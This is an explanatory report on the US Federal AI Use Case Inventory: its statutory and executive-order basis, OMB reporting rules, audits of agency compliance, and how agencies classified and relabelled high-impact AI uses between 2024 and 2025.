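# The US Federal AI Use Case Inventory: Origins, Compliance and Findings

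## What the inventory is, who requires it and who compiles it

The US Federal AI Use Case Inventory is a public list of how civilian US government agencies use or plan to use artificial intelligence. Each agency compiles its own list once a year, sends it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and posts a public version on its website. OMB, the White House office that instructs agencies on reporting, merges the public versions into one government-wide file, the consolidated inventory. The latest one covers reporting year 2025, came out in April 2026 and has entries from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

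The inventory counts use cases, not systems. A use case is one specific purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so the same product can appear more than once. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) linked entries across three years of the inventory and found two titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR". One belonged to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the other to the US National Central Bureau, both part of the Justice Department.

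Each entry is a completed questionnaire, such as the National Archives' entry for "AI based Semantic Search for National Archives Catalog". Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an entry can have up to 23 general fields, though early-stage uses need fewer. Some fields give the use's name, agency, bureau and contact address. In others, the agency describes in free text the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. The rest cover the stage of development (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired), any vendor, the data behind the model, any personal information involved, and any demographic variables the model takes as inputs. The agency also answers a multiple-choice question on whether the use is "high-impact". If the answer is yes and the use is fully deployed, the agency must complete nine more fields on safeguards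 such as testing and appeals.

The questionnaire has changed from year to year. Das and colleagues counted 10 fields in the consolidated file for 2023, 62 in the 2024 file and 36 in the 2025 file.

### The count before the inventory

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned the first systematic count of federal AI uses from researchers at Stanford and New York University. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) started from a directory of roughly 300 agencies, bureaus and offices. The researchers dropped 125 with fewer than 400 employees and 21 with military or intelligence work, which left 142. They surveyed agency officials while piloting the method, but decided that searching the web agency by agency was the most reliable way to find uses. They ran the searches from January to August 2019 and added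 uses they found in press releases, congressional testimony and academic studies.

Engstrom and colleagues found 157 use cases at 64 of the 142 agencies, or 45%. They counted any case in which an agency had at least considered AI for a core function, and only 53 of the 157 were fully deployed. They excluded pure research, but acknowledged that the line between research and use was often hard to draw. They also warned that non-public information might give a different picture. For 61% of the uses, public documents did not show precisely which methods the agency was using. A search of public documents finds only what agencies have chosen to publicize, and the only way to overcome that limit is to require agencies to report their uses themselves.

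### What Executive Order 13960 ordered

President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) on December 3, 2020. The order sets out nine principles for government AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, secure and traceable. Section 5 requires every covered agency to prepare an annual inventory of its current and planned "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI use cases.

Agencies also had to check the AI they already used against the order and, within 120 days of finishing the inventory, adopt a plan to bring each application that did not comply into compliance or retire it. After finishing the inventory, they had 60 days to share their lists with one another and 120 days to publish them, "to the extent practicable". If every step had taken the full time allowed, the first public lists would have appeared around the end of November 2021. Agencies began publishing in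 June 2022, according to Digital Government Hub's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*.

The order left out a good deal:

- the Defense Department and agencies that lie wholly within the intelligence community
- AI in defense or national security systems, whichever agency runs them
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors or map navigation
- research and development
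- independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission

The last of these is a larger gap than it looks, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had ten use cases in the 2020 count, the second-highest number of any agency or subagency.

### Two statutes, one of which expires

Congress has passed two laws in this area with similar, easily confused names. The text of both appears in the notes to the *Responsibility of Director* section in title 40 of the U.S. Code.

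The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law on December 27, 2020, a few weeks after the executive order. It does not mention an inventory. It required OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI within 270 days and to update it every two years for ten years. Each agency must then publish a plan for complying with the memorandum, or a written statement that it does not use AI and does not expect to. The Act also created an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, to advise other agencies and spread good practice. The section on the center expired after five years, on December 27, 2025.

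The inventory requirement comes from section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization law. Under that section, OMB must require each agency head to prepare and maintain an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it public. The Defense Department and the intelligence community are exempt here too, but independent regulators are not.

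Agencies can confuse the two laws. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the AI in Government Act, specifically its provisions on compliance plans, as the legal basis for the Board's list. OMB's memorandum on agency AI instead cites section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act.

The statutory duty is temporary. Section 7225 obliges OMB to act within 60 days of enactment and "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The Act became law on December 23, 2022, so the 60 days ended on February 21, 2023, and the five years end on about February 21, 2028. The word "thereafter" points to this date rather than December 2027, exactly five years after enactment, when two other provisions of the Act expire. If OMB keeps to its 2025 timetable, agencies will post their lists for reporting year 2027 a few weeks before the duty ends.

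The inventory could continue after that, because Executive Order 13960 has no end date and OMB's current memorandum also requires a yearly list. But a president can revoke the order, and OMB can replace the memorandum, without a vote in Congress. The requirement would be least secure for independent regulators, because the order never covered them and only the memorandum would still bind them.

### Why the inventory outlived Executive Order 14110

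The inventory has already survived the revocation of one of the orders it rested on. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety with more than 100 requirements for agencies. OMB followed it in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, on how agencies should govern their AI. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) based that year's inventory on section 7225 and the Biden order, and expressly superseded the older inventory guidance under Executive Order 13960. President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, but the inventory continued.

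Agencies still had to compile the inventory, because the Biden order had changed the instructions but was not the only source of the requirement. The 2022 statute and Trump's own 2020 order still applied, and M-24-10 stayed in place until OMB replaced it in April. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 government-wide AI requirements that were current in July 2025, including the annual inventory. OMB's 2025 instructions went back to citing Executive Order 13960 where the 2024 instructions had cited the Biden order.

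M-24-10 kept the annual inventory and required much more reporting on risk. Agencies had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety and report on the safeguards for those uses. Agencies, including the Defense Department, also had to give OMB aggregate figures for uses they did not have to list individually.

Its replacement is M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The tone is very different, with much more emphasis on removing bureaucratic barriers, but most of the reporting requirements remain. Agencies must inventory their uses at least once a year, submit the list to OMB and post a public version. Minimum safeguards for risky uses also remain, now under the single category of high-impact AI. The memorandum covers independent regulators, which Executive Order 13960 did not, as OMB notes in a footnote. In its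 2025 instructions, OMB no longer asks the Defense Department for aggregate figures on its uses.

### The yearly cycle

Each round begins with OMB's instructions, which set the questions, exclusions and deadlines. The 2020 order gave the job of setting the criteria and format to the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' heads of information technology. Since the 2024 round, however, OMB has issued the instructions, and the council's statutory role is to be consulted and to help agencies share their lists.

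M-25-21 makes each agency's Chief AI Officer responsible for maintaining its inventory and tracking which uses are high-impact. Agency heads may give the role to an existing chief information or data officer with enough expertise. The largest agencies must also have an AI governance board, with a chair at deputy-secretary level and the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. The board includes the offices for budget, law, privacy and civil rights, whose staff are likely to know of uses that the technology office has missed.

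For the 2025 round, agencies had to submit their inventories to OMB through an online form by December 22, 2025. The submissions include uses that the public will not see, since agencies indicate in one field whether they want to withhold an entry. OMB then works with the agencies to check the submissions against the required fields. By January 28, 2026, each agency had to post its releasable entries as a spreadsheet on its own website, at an address ending in "/ai". An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice.

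Agencies also post a second, shorter list of routine commercial uses, such as summarizing reports or transcribing meetings. OMB calls this the "consolidated" list, which is confusing because the government-wide file has the same name. On the Federal Reserve page, for instance, "Consolidated Use Cases" covers only the Board's own routine uses.

In the last step, OMB merges the agencies' inventories. It first used the website AI.gov as the central repository, according to govCDOiq's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*. With the 2024 round it moved to GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, where OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) also holds the 2023 file. For the 2025 round, OMB compiled submissions that agencies had already "publicly posted", as the page for its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* described before the release, so OMB has a fuller list than the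 one it publishes.

Journalists and researchers usually quote the consolidated file, which has the weakest legal basis of any part of the cycle. Section 7225 requires agency inventories, but OMB is only "encouraged" to have a central public directory built. The file can also go out of date, because agencies may revise their own lists at any time. In 2026, they had to update their entries to reflect an April 3 deadline for putting safeguards on high-impact uses in place. Consolidating the lists also doesn't correct errors in them. When GAO first reviewed the agency lists in 2023, it found incomplete and inaccurate data.

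### Bills in Congress

The best-known attempt in Congress to strengthen federal AI governance is the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress. It would have added a subchapter on AI to chapter 35 of title 44, the part of the US Code that covers federal information policy, with requirements ranging from the design and purchase of AI systems to their oversight. The House oversight committee amended the bill and sent it to the full House with a report, *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). The bill lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

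The PREPARED for AI Act, S. 4495, also failed to pass the Senate. The committee's substitute text would have defined "use case" in law as the ways and context in which AI is deployed for a specific objective. It would also have let OMB issue binding guidance and required the office to brief Congress every year on how agencies were carrying out the Act.

A newer bill is much longer but covers less of this subject. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* on April 27, 2026, and the House referred it to seven committees. One subtitle deals with agency AI officers, a council for them and reports by GAO. It would give a statutory basis to the officials who compile the inventory, whose posts now rest on an OMB memorandum. None of the bill's section headings concerns the inventory itself, and the subtitle on AI officers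 has its own sunset clause.

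## Deciding which uses to report, and checking that the list is complete

Each agency decides for itself which of its AI uses belong in the inventory, under rules that OMB sets. In the 2025 round, those rules came down to five questions:

1. Does the technology meet the legal definition of AI? If not, it stays off the list.
2. Is it part of a national security system, or in use within the intelligence community? If so, it stays off.
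3. Is it basic or applied research? If so, it stays off, with three exceptions.
4. Is it one of 20 common uses of commercial AI? If so, the agency can usually report it collectively instead of writing a separate entry.
5. Does the law allow the agency to keep the entry, or part of it, from the public?

In cases of doubt about listing a use, OMB told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion".

### How the rules work

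The definition of AI, which comes from section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, is broad. One of its five alternative tests covers any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve its performance when exposed to data. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, but the outside experts who contributed to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, described "rules-based expert systems" as a conventional kind of AI.

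An agency must list a use as soon as it starts developing or buying the AI, regardless of who built the system or whether it runs inside a larger product. If the agency gives up a use it listed the year before, it must list that use once more, as retired.

The national security exclusion applies to individual uses, so a civilian department can leave out one system and list the rest. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory but must still report waivers, which are decisions to excuse a use from required safeguards. It must tell OMB about each waiver within 30 days, and it must also publish a summary. In principle, the public could learn that the department had waived a safeguard for a use that appears in no inventory.

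Research is harder to sort. An agency must list a research project if the aim is to develop a particular AI application for agency use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions or outcomes about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move it into operations. Much of an agency's applied research could arguably meet the first condition. The government technology news site FedScoop reported in *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* that agencies have found the boundary confusing in the past, and some changes from year to year reflect only better reporting. How an agency reads the rule can greatly affect how many entries it lists. NASA, for example, describes the projects in its *AI Inventory* as using AI for research and to create tools. Its inventory grew by about 2,260% to 425 entries in the 2025 round, according to FedScoop.

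The 20 common uses include scheduling meetings, drafting documents, generating code, sorting email, managing cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by facial recognition. The 2020 executive order exempted many uses like these. OMB now holds that agencies can't omit them entirely under the 2022 statute, but that a separate entry for every instance would be impracticable. Each agency therefore certifies once, for all its offices, which of the 20 it has. It doesn't have to name the product or give the number of users, so a chatbot that thousands of employees use for drafting can appear as a single line. High-impact uses always need their own entry.

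An agency may withhold an entry from the public only if publishing it would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, for instance because the information is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB also bars agencies from withholding a use merely because it isn't public-facing, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment.

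These are sensible limits, but outsiders have little way to check that agencies respect them. OMB sees the withheld entries, but agencies don't have to publish how many there are or the reasons for withholding them. The only figures they must publish are how many withheld uses have waivers and how many safeguards they waived for each use. Agencies may also remove the identifier from published entries, which makes a use harder to follow from one year to the next.

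### Two examples

Suppose several offices in an agency use a commercial chatbot to summarize long reports. The chatbot is AI, and this is ordinary office work, not research or national security. Summarizing a lengthy report is on OMB's list of common uses, so the agency can report it once for all the offices, and there is probably nothing to withhold. If officials relied on the summaries to decide people's benefit claims, the use could become high-impact and would need its own entry. It is less clear whether the agency could use collective reporting for a summarizer it built itself. OMB allows collective reporting because off-the-shelf products are widespread, but the item on its list covers any use of AI to summarize a report.

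The other example, a real one, is a Small Business Administration (SBA) pilot to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found the pilot was missing from the inventory. SBA, which provides loans, advice and help with government contracts to small firms, signed a $300,000 deal for the pilot with the software company Palantir in January 2026. In July, it announced that it was expanding the work to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud (SBA, 2026).

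OMB's rules seem to give SBA no reason to leave the pilot out. The inspector general treats it as AI, with a model that could flag loans as fraudulent. It has no evident connection to national security. Even if SBA regarded the pilot as research, it would have to list it, because the aim is an application for the agency's own use. Fraud detection isn't one of the 20 common uses. SBA might have grounds to withhold details that would help people evade detection, but it could hardly withhold the pilot's existence after announcing it in a news release.

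SBA managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, and the inspector general disagreed. That dispute affects which safeguards apply, but the pilot belongs in the inventory either way. SBA could more plausibly defend the omission on timing, because it launched the pilot in 2026 and agencies had to submit their 2025 lists to OMB by December 22. But a use counts from the buying stage, so a contract signed in January may well have been reportable in December. SBA also didn't post its list until March 12, well after signing the contract, and OMB encourages agencies to keep their public lists up to date.

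### The 2025 deadlines and the shutdown

In internal guidance dated June 27, 2025, OMB told agencies to compile their 2025 inventories by November 4 and publish them by December 2, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. The November deadline fell during the government shutdown, and OMB moved the submission deadline to December 22 and the publication deadline to January 28. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said the new schedule took account of the shutdown and the holidays, FedScoop reported.

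Some agencies also missed the new date. The Environmental Protection Agency first posted its list on February 10, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, and SBA was about six weeks late. OMB had put its instructions online in earlier years, but this time FedScoop had to obtain them independently, so the public had no official notice of when the lists were due or what they should contain.

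OMB also stopped asking agencies for the identifying numbers of contracts under which they bought AI. Agencies had to give these in the 2024 round, but in 2025 they only had to name the vendor, as FedScoop noted. Contract numbers would make it easier for outsiders to find missing uses by comparing the inventory with public spending records, where a purchase like SBA's Palantir pilot can appear even if the agency never lists it.

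### Whether agencies published a list at all

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) report the first systematic check of how agencies were carrying out the 2020 order. They published it as a white paper in 2022 and presented it at a conference the following year. Between late October and mid-November 2022, they searched public sources by hand, covering up to 220 agencies. Roughly half had not published an inventory, though the exact share depends on which agencies are counted. Some agencies without one were demonstrably using machine learning.

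Problems with compliance went beyond the inventory. Lawrence and colleagues identified 45 separate requirements in the 2020 order, a 2019 order on AI leadership and the AI in Government Act, and could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of them. They acknowledged that a search of public material can miss work inside agencies. This limitation is serious for some of the requirements but much less so for the inventory, because the 2020 order required agencies to publish it.

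Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. It was unclear which agencies and subagencies had to report, which applications counted as AI, and what it meant when an agency published nothing. OMB has since addressed the last problem by requiring agencies that use no AI to post a notice.

### Whether the entries were complete

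GAO went further in December 2023 and checked the contents of 23 large civilian agencies' fiscal year 2022 inventories against the federal instructions. Three of the agencies reported no uses, and the other 20 reported about 1,200, of which only about 200 were in operation. Five of the 20 gave full information for every use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Some left out required facts, such as the stage of development or whether the entry could be made public, and two agencies listed uses they later decided were not AI.

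GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including one to each of 15 agencies to correct its inventory. Ten agencies agreed with their recommendations, and most of the rest agreed in part or took no position. GAO's status list, with notes running to August 2024, shows four recommendations closed and 31 open, including all 15 on inventories.

That count looks worse than it is because it predates the 2024 round, in which many agencies planned to make their corrections. Treasury told GAO in June 2024 that it was waiting for OMB's new instructions, which came out on August 14. Transportation had already submitted a list, but prepared it under an earlier year's instructions. Seven agencies gave target dates between September 2024 and January 2025 for correcting their inventories. Waiting for instructions doesn't explain every gap, since Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs both gave GAO their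 2023 inventories as evidence of progress, and GAO found that required information was still missing.

In its audit, GAO compared the entries that agencies had reported with the instructions, which works well for finding blank fields but not for finding missing uses. An inventory could therefore be among the five counted as complete and still leave out some of the agency's AI.

### Whether agencies looked for every use

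Stanford researchers returned to the subject in January 2025 to examine how agencies planned to find their AI uses. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reviews the plans that agencies had to publish under M-24-10, OMB's 2024 memorandum. By October 20, 2024, 42 agencies had published a plan, and another 13 had stated that they had no AI use to plan for. The researchers scored the plans on 18 criteria, five of which concern the inventory.

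| What the plan described | Agencies, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A process for collecting uses from all subagencies | 31 (74%) |
| How the inventory would cover all potential uses | 23 (55%) |
| Steps to make the information in it complete | 21 (50%) |
| How the agency would track changes to existing uses | 21 (50%) |
| Procedures for collecting uses that might qualify for exclusion | 15 (36%) |

Nineteen of the 42 agencies (45%) did not explain how they would make their inventory comprehensive. The figure for exclusions is lower still. An agency that never collects its possible exclusions cannot check centrally whether each office was right to leave a use out.

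A plan is weak evidence of what an agency actually does. M-24-10 did not require the plans to address all of its directives, so an agency could have a thorough process that its plan leaves out. An agency could also fail to carry out the process it described. The researchers also had to reconstruct OMB's template from wording that recurred across the plans.

Twenty-eight of the 42 agencies reported barriers to responsible AI use, commonly a shortage of money, skilled staff or computing infrastructure. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI and acceptable uses had kept changing since M-24-10 came out. Of the 80 publicly named Chief AI Officers, 71 also held another post. Officers at larger agencies told Wang and colleagues that making the role a dedicated job had benefits.

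In July 2025, GAO reported that generative AI use at selected agencies had increased about ninefold between 2023 and 2024. That growth would also have made it harder for an agency to rely on its technology office to know about every use.

### How SBA missed its own uses

SBA relied on its technology office in this way. In 2021, the agency adopted a machine learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs, but its officials believed that it had no uses to report publicly for 2021 through 2023. They told GAO that they had missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the Office of the Chief Information Officer. SBA was among the 23 agencies in GAO's 2023 audit, and was presumably one of the three that reported no uses. Only a later investigation, with interviews and access to internal records, established that this was wrong.

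In 2024 SBA introduced a central form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency. The agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses at various stages of adoption and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether SBA had sent the list to OMB, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

SBA then paused all its AI uses in March 2025, pending a management review and new policies. In September, officials said they intended to meet OMB's deadlines. The agency posted its first inventory on March 12, 2026, more than five years after the executive order. It listed seven uses in early stages of development. GAO recommended written policies and clear responsibilities for the inventory. SBA agreed, and GAO listed the recommendation as open when it published the report in May.

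When the inspector general issued the advisory in September, SBA still had not finished its AI strategy, and its AI governance board had not met. Managers said they had spent the past year improving infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability to prepare for more advanced tools, Bracken reported. The inspector general made six recommendations, including a process to collect every AI use across the agency and update the inventory at least once a year. SBA agreed to all six.

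SBA's record is unusually poor, and other agencies may not miss as many uses. But its early omissions had an ordinary cause, and both of the known missing uses were for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. This work has real consequences for borrowers and is part of the agency's core business, which a search confined to the technology office is most likely to miss.

### The 2026 round

As of early December 2026, OMB has published no instructions or dates for the 2026 round. It may have sent them to agencies privately, as it did in June 2025. NASA says on its inventory page that it has submitted its list to OMB "for 2026", but this probably refers to the 2025 inventory, which agencies published in 2026.

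Agencies have to update their inventories every year even without new instructions, and GAO reads the 2022 statute as requiring reports through 2027. Under the 2025 rules, SBA would have to include the Palantir pilot in its next inventory because the agency launched it in 2026 and has since expanded it.

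## Classifying a use as high-impact and reporting its safeguards

After an agency adds an AI use to its inventory, it must decide whether the use is risky enough to need safeguards. The label it chooses also determines how much it must tell the public about the use.

### The 2024 and 2025 definitions

M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), had two categories of risky use, rights-impacting and safety-impacting, and a use could be both. M-25-21 merged them into one category, high-impact. Small differences in wording matter because memos like these turn general principles into procedures that agencies can follow. Friedler and Selbst (2025) call such memos "intermediate instruments" in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*.

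Accounts of the change differ, but the texts of the memos settle which is correct. According to Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026), the 2024 rules covered uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and the Trump administration changed this to uses that are "the principal basis" for outcomes. Das and colleagues treat "principal basis" as part of the 2024 test too.

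| | Rights-impacting (M-24-10) | Safety-impacting (M-24-10) | High-impact (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output | "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" | "produces an action or serves as a principal basis for a decision" | "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" |
| Effect | "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant" | "potential to significantly impact the safety" of people, the environment, infrastructure or assets | "legal, material, binding, or significant" |
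| When OMB presumes a listed purpose is risky | If the AI will "control or significantly influence the outcomes" | If the AI will "control or significantly influence the outcomes" | If the AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action" |

The phrase "principal basis" predates 2025 and appears in both of the 2024 definitions. The words Brookings quotes for 2024 come from the appendix to M-24-10 that lists purposes OMB presumed to be risky.

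In 2025, OMB narrowed its presumption about which AI tools are high-impact. In 2024, it presumed that a tool was risky if, for example, the tool significantly influenced the identification of criminal suspects. An agency could drop the label only after determining that the tool's output was not a principal basis for any decision. The 2025 presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis, which is nearly circular. Read literally, it lets an agency argue that a tool that only influences decisions was never presumed high-impact. Many agencies instead label such tools "presumed high-impact but determined not".

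Exempting a use also became easier. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a use, and only after a documented risk assessment of the particular system. The officer had to tell OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the determination, with written notice to the Chief AI Officer. OMB can ask to see these determinations, and agencies must still publish a summary of each.

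OMB cut the lists of presumed uses from 28 items, one of which appeared under both categories, to 15. Biometric identification, predictions of reoffending, immigration risk assessments, medical devices and eligibility for benefits remain. So does detecting fraud against government services, the kind of work the Small Business Administration's loan pilot does. OMB dropped election infrastructure, industrial emissions, emotion detection, child custody and most items on education. Neither list is exhaustive, so a dropped purpose can still meet the definition. A tool that decides who gets student aid affects access to education, which the 2025 definition names.

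### The safeguards and the questions about them

M-25-21 requires seven minimum risk management practices for high-impact uses:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, which a reviewer from outside the development team checks and the official who accepts the risk signs
- monitoring for poor performance and harmful effects
- training for the people who operate the AI
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
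- timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback, where appropriate

The nine extra fields for deployed high-impact uses cover these practices, with separate fields for the impact assessment, the potential impacts and the independent review. If an agency determines that a use it presumed high-impact is not, it must provide a written justification instead of completing these fields. Agencies don't have to do either for uses they simply label "not high-impact".

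For rights-impacting uses, M-24-10 also required agencies to test for significant disparities between demographic groups, notify people when AI led to a decision against them, and let people opt out in favor of a human where practicable. M-25-21 dropped these as separate requirements, although an impact assessment must still describe plans to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, whereas M-24-10 had no such exemption for pilots in real-world conditions.

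### Extensions and waivers

Agencies originally had until December 1, 2024, to put the safeguards in place. Those that could not do so for a particular use could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. By December 16, agencies had reported 227 risky uses, and 206 of them (91%) had an extension, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). Another official summary, *AI in Action* (2024), describes OMB as granting extensions in "select cases", which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

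The same summary reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of risky uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Both sets of figures can be true, because a single missing safeguard was enough to require an extension. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024) reports that agencies most often asked for more time on practices such as independent evaluation and mitigating emerging risks. The 91% applies only to OMB's first release of the 2024 data. Agencies later added entries, and the number of risky uses rose to 351.

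The extensions would have run out by December 1, 2025, but OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 before then and set a new deadline of April 3, 2026. M-25-21 has no extensions but keeps waivers on much the same terms. A Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard for a specific use after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must recertify each waiver every year.

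Waivers have been rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it labels the tool not high-impact, so the tool should not need a waiver.

### Following the same uses from 2024 to 2025

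To see how agencies applied the new category, researchers have to match uses between the 2024 and 2025 files without reliable identifiers. OMB lets agencies remove the identifiers. The consolidated 2024 file has none, and 704 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 file lack one.

Das and colleagues therefore matched entries by their contents, always within the same agency. They first linked 1,162 pairs by title. Most had identical titles after minor clean-up. In a few cases, they also used the bureau to tell duplicate titles apart, or accepted a pair because one entry's long title was the beginning of the other's. They then scored the remaining pairs for similarity, with 72% of the weight on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the bureau. An algorithm picked the best one-to-one pairings, and the first author reviewed the 186 most promising. He accepted 170, such as "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir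 prototype)" with "Taxpayer 90", and rejected 16. The 1,332 total matches covered about 62% of the 2024 entries.

Of these, 272 were risky uses in 2024:

| 2024 label | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed but determined not | Not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting only | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 |
| Safety-impacting only | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 |

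84% of the uses kept an equivalent label, and 44 lost it. For 18 of the 28 that moved directly to "not high-impact", the agency gave no reason, and the rules did not require one.

Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses by agency and name and got a very similar result. Agencies kept the label on 175 of the risky uses (about 85%) and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The agreement is reassuring, but both studies rely on the same files and match uses largely by name, so neither can follow a use whose name changed too much to match. Roughly 80 of the 351 risky uses from 2024 have no match in the study by Das and colleagues.

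The overall totals show little about how agencies relabelled existing uses. Brookings counted 351 risky uses in 2024, or 16.5% of the inventory, and 445 high-impact uses in 2025, or 12.3%. The share fell because the inventory grew faster than the number of risky uses. Among uses matched across the two years, agencies moved 44 out of the risky category and 21 into it, so the increase in the number of risky uses came from entries with no match in the 2024 file.

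The written justifications are often uninformative. The 2025 file has 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact but determined were not. Agencies gave reasons for 109, but Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, restating OMB's definition and denying that the use meets it. One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, which the department labeled rights-impacting in 2024. It described the tool's outputs identically in both years. Some of these determinations may well be right, but nobody outside the department can tell whether it assessed each use or applied the same answer by default.

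Other justifications do not address the test. Customs and Border Protection noted that its facial matching for airline check-in was optional for travelers, and the Energy Department put off the decision in several entries because the use was still in development.

Answers to other questions also changed, mostly at particular agencies. Das and colleagues compared four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both years: who developed the AI, what data it used, whether it involved personal information, and whether it had a security authorization. Justice, which had left many of these blank in 2024, supplied 89% of the answers added in 2025. Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of the answers given in 2024 but missing in 2025. For example, VA reported in 2024 that its Care Assessment Needs Score used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left that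 field blank, with no sign that the system had changed.

### The April 2026 deadline

After April 3, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that lacked the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 file lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies had first posted many of these entries well before the deadline, so a blank could mean a safeguard was missing, unfinished or merely unreported. VA left the field on potential impacts blank for 94 deployed high-impact uses.

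Around the deadline, VA completed all nine fields for 90 deployed uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which ended the reporting requirement for those four. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found that other agencies had reclassified uses. Energy changed Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory still listed the independent review as incomplete.

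Energy's new label for Copilot is probably more accurate, because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But readers can't tell from a label change alone whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding unfinished work.

The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked in April. In January, Homeland Security had listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The high-impact uses included Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration agents had used since May 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the app's impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

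The Department of Homeland Security finally updated its inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department generally filled in the safeguard fields but removed some information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the answers it had already provided. ICE moved a license plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard answers, all of which had read "in-progress". The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact and reported on its safeguards.

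### PATTERN and Hurricane Score

PATTERN, a Justice Department tool that scores people's risk of reoffending, had two entries in 2024, both rights-impacting. It again had two entries in 2025, which Das and colleagues found described the same kind of output. The Office of Justice Programs labelled its entry high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

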